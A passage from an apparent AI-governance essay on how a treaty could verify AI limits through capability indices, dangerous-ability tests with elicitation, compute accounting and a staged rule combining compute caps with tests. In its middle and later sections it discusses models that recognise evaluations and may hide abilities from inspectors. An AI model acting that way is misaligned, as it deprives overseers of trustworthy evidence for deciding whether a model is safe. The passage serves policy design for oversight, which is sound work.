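Even then, negotiators would need a reason to choose 205. The distance between scores depends on the statistical model behind the index, as with IQ, and no particular ability appears at a particular score. An AI model that scored 190 could be unusually good at designing viruses. An index measures general progress better than compute does, but it doesn't identify the score at which models become dangerous.

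Kaplan thinks an index would be harder to manipulate than loss if a treaty limited it. To lower its score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor could detect the lie by comparing the test results with the product. This is a good argument about companies with customers, but a government that trained a model for secret use would have no product to compare, and could give inspectors a deliberately weakened version.

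### Tests for dangerous abilities

A treaty could prohibit abilities directly, such as running an AI research project without human help. Companies already use capability thresholds in their safety policies. This approach comes closest to what the drafters want to prevent, and it would apply equally to small, efficient models and large ones.

A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, but one that fails may still have it, because the testers may have used poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of bringing out a model's full ability. Inspectors can reduce the risk of missing an ability by briefly training a copy of the model on the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. They can then at least estimate what a competent person who stole the model could achieve with modest effort.

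A separate problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the model was hiding an ability. Kaplan's four-model audit has the same weakness, because the model with the best alignment score, Fable 5.2, was also the most aware of being tested.

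Outside evaluators need much deeper access than inspectors counting chips do. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators working inside the company try to verify or refute them. It warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

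A first attempt showed how sensitive such access is. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence about how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic was a willing participant, and both organizations are American. A Chinese inspector would presumably see less, and would have to persuade Beijing of the inspection's conclusions without revealing the evidence for them.

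Regulators could also limit estimated risk instead of any single ability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, consider this the ideal in the long run, with independent assessors judging each company. Their example rule would require each company to cause less than a 1 percent existential risk per month. Drafters would have to set such limits carefully, because a company at exactly 1 percent every month would cause a total risk of about 11 percent in a year and 70 percent in ten years. An assessor could hardly distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent, and Lifland and colleagues concede that subjective judgements leave more room for government incompetence or malice.

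### Limits on how companies use their computing

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Larsen, has proposed limiting the computing that companies spend on making AI more capable. This limit would cover experiments as well as final training runs, so it would slow the discovery of new methods, which a limit on the size of each run would hardly affect.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report how it uses its chips. The company would record every job, including who started it, which chips it used, how long it ran, and what code and data it used. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into work that improves capabilities and work that doesn't. The company would publish the share in each category, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the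 work that doesn't improve capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the report.

In their example, a company without a limit spends 66 percent of its computing on capabilities research. That includes 2 percent for customers' requests whose results the company later uses in training. Under a limit, the figure falls to 20 percent, and serving customers takes up 51 percent.

Lifland and colleagues suggest stricter shares for an American law. At least 70 percent of a company's computing would go to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. A company could try to pass off capabilities research as safety research, so the law would require it to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with few exceptions. Competitors could then use anything valuable. The government would measure capabilities, for instance with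 Epoch AI's index, and change the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

They suggest two other options. As a stopgap, the government could require companies to use all their computing for customers, which would halt training. Or it could let companies use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. At the recent rate of progress, such a model would be about 12 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic is trying a voluntary waiting period of 14 days, which corresponds to less than one point.

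These are proposals for domestic law, although Lifland and colleagues think they could also work internationally with some changes. Their group's earlier plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, instead has countries agree to pace frontier AI development together, as part of a broader set of policies, before serious domestic regulation begins.

A limit on capabilities research depends on how that research is defined. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three conditions for a definition: restricting the activities it covers must substantially slow progress, companies must not be able to escape it by relabelling their work, and experts must mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three, but it would also restrict safety research and service to customers. Westover and Sheffield therefore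 allow exceptions and count doubtful cases as capabilities research.

The definition excludes activities that need little computing, on the assumption that they are negligible. That is reasonable for most engineering, but the transformer's advantage over older networks was visible in experiments of about 10^15 FLOP. A company could make a similar discovery within the part of its budget that the definition excludes.

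Dean and Larsen concede that their basic accounting method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They claim auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with additional measures. Two of the attacks that worry them most, using unrecorded chips and misclassifying research, can happen without deliberate deception. Checking the random sample of 30 projects would reveal large errors but often miss small ones. If 2 percent of the work labelled as harmless were really capabilities research, the sample would include some of it only about 45 percent of the time.

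An error of 6 percent is tolerable for a policy of slowing down but much too large for a prohibition. If the error means 6 percent of all computing, a company that reported using 20 percent for research might really be using 26 percent, which is still far below 66 percent. But in a company with a million H100s, 6 percent is 60,000 chips. At the MIRI drafters' figure of about 10^15 useful FLOP/s per chip, those chips perform about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for 1,900 training runs at the Strict Threshold.

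A fixed share also lets research computing grow with the company's total. If a company cut research from 66 to 20 percent of its computing but tripled its total every year, its research computing would return to the original amount after about 13 months. A treaty would need to limit the absolute amount of research computing as well as the share.

### Compute to start, tests to continue

The MIRI draft already has part of a combined rule, since monitored runs need approval before they start and the technical body can pause them. But it doesn't specify when inspectors must test or what result would stop a run. Negotiators could fill this gap with four steps.

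1. **Before the run**, the developer reports the planned compute and a forecast of the model's loss, based on smaller runs. Inspectors refuse any run above the compute limit.
2. **During pre-training**, inspectors measure the loss on a secret text sample. If it is well below the forecast, the run stops until the developer has explained why, since the cause may be an unreported method.
3. **At fixed points**, for example at 10, 30 and 100 percent of the permitted compute and again during reinforcement learning, inspectors train a copy of the model on dangerous tasks and test it. The run continues only if the results rule out the prohibited abilities. An unclear result stops it.
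4. **After the run**, inspectors repeat the tests when someone finds a better way of using the model. If it then fails, the operator has to withdraw it.

The delay would be considerable but bearable. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 12 days on 1,000 H100s. If the three tests at the fixed points took a week each, the run would take nearly five weeks, plus the time for reinforcement learning and its tests.

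A compute limit makes up for the main weakness of capability tests, which is that they come late. No developer could legally train a model far larger than any that inspectors had examined, so a very dangerous model would be less likely to appear before the first test. Inspectors could also confirm the compute of a declared run from the hardware, even if they distrusted the developer's test results. The tests, in turn, could reveal what a FLOP count leaves out, such as a model that had become unexpectedly strong through a better method, distillation or reinforcement learning, so that it could be stopped below the compute limit. Loss serves only as an alarm here, so a developer who distorted it would still face the other checks.

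The same procedure could make it safer to raise the limit. If all the models trained with 10^24 FLOP passed, the technical body could permit 3 × 10^24, test again, and continue in threefold steps. Six steps would bring the limit above the largest runs of 2025. Each decision would still require extrapolation, but only to models trained with up to three times as much compute as those already tested.

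The two checks aren't independent, however. Suppose the compute limit fails to stop 10 percent of dangerous runs and the tests miss 20 percent of dangerous models. If the failures were unrelated, 2 percent of dangerous runs would get past both. But a new method that produces a very capable model with little compute may also produce one that recognises tests and hides its abilities. In the worst case, every dangerous model that got past the compute limit would also get past the tests, so 10 percent of dangerous runs would get past both.

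A combined rule also depends on inspectors knowing about a training run. They could not test models trained at a hidden site, and under the MIRI draft's thresholds they would not test models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP. Lowering that threshold as methods improve would subject more models to testing, but it would also require inspecting many more universities and small companies. Existing models would need testing too, and nobody can withdraw a model whose parameters are public, even if it fails.
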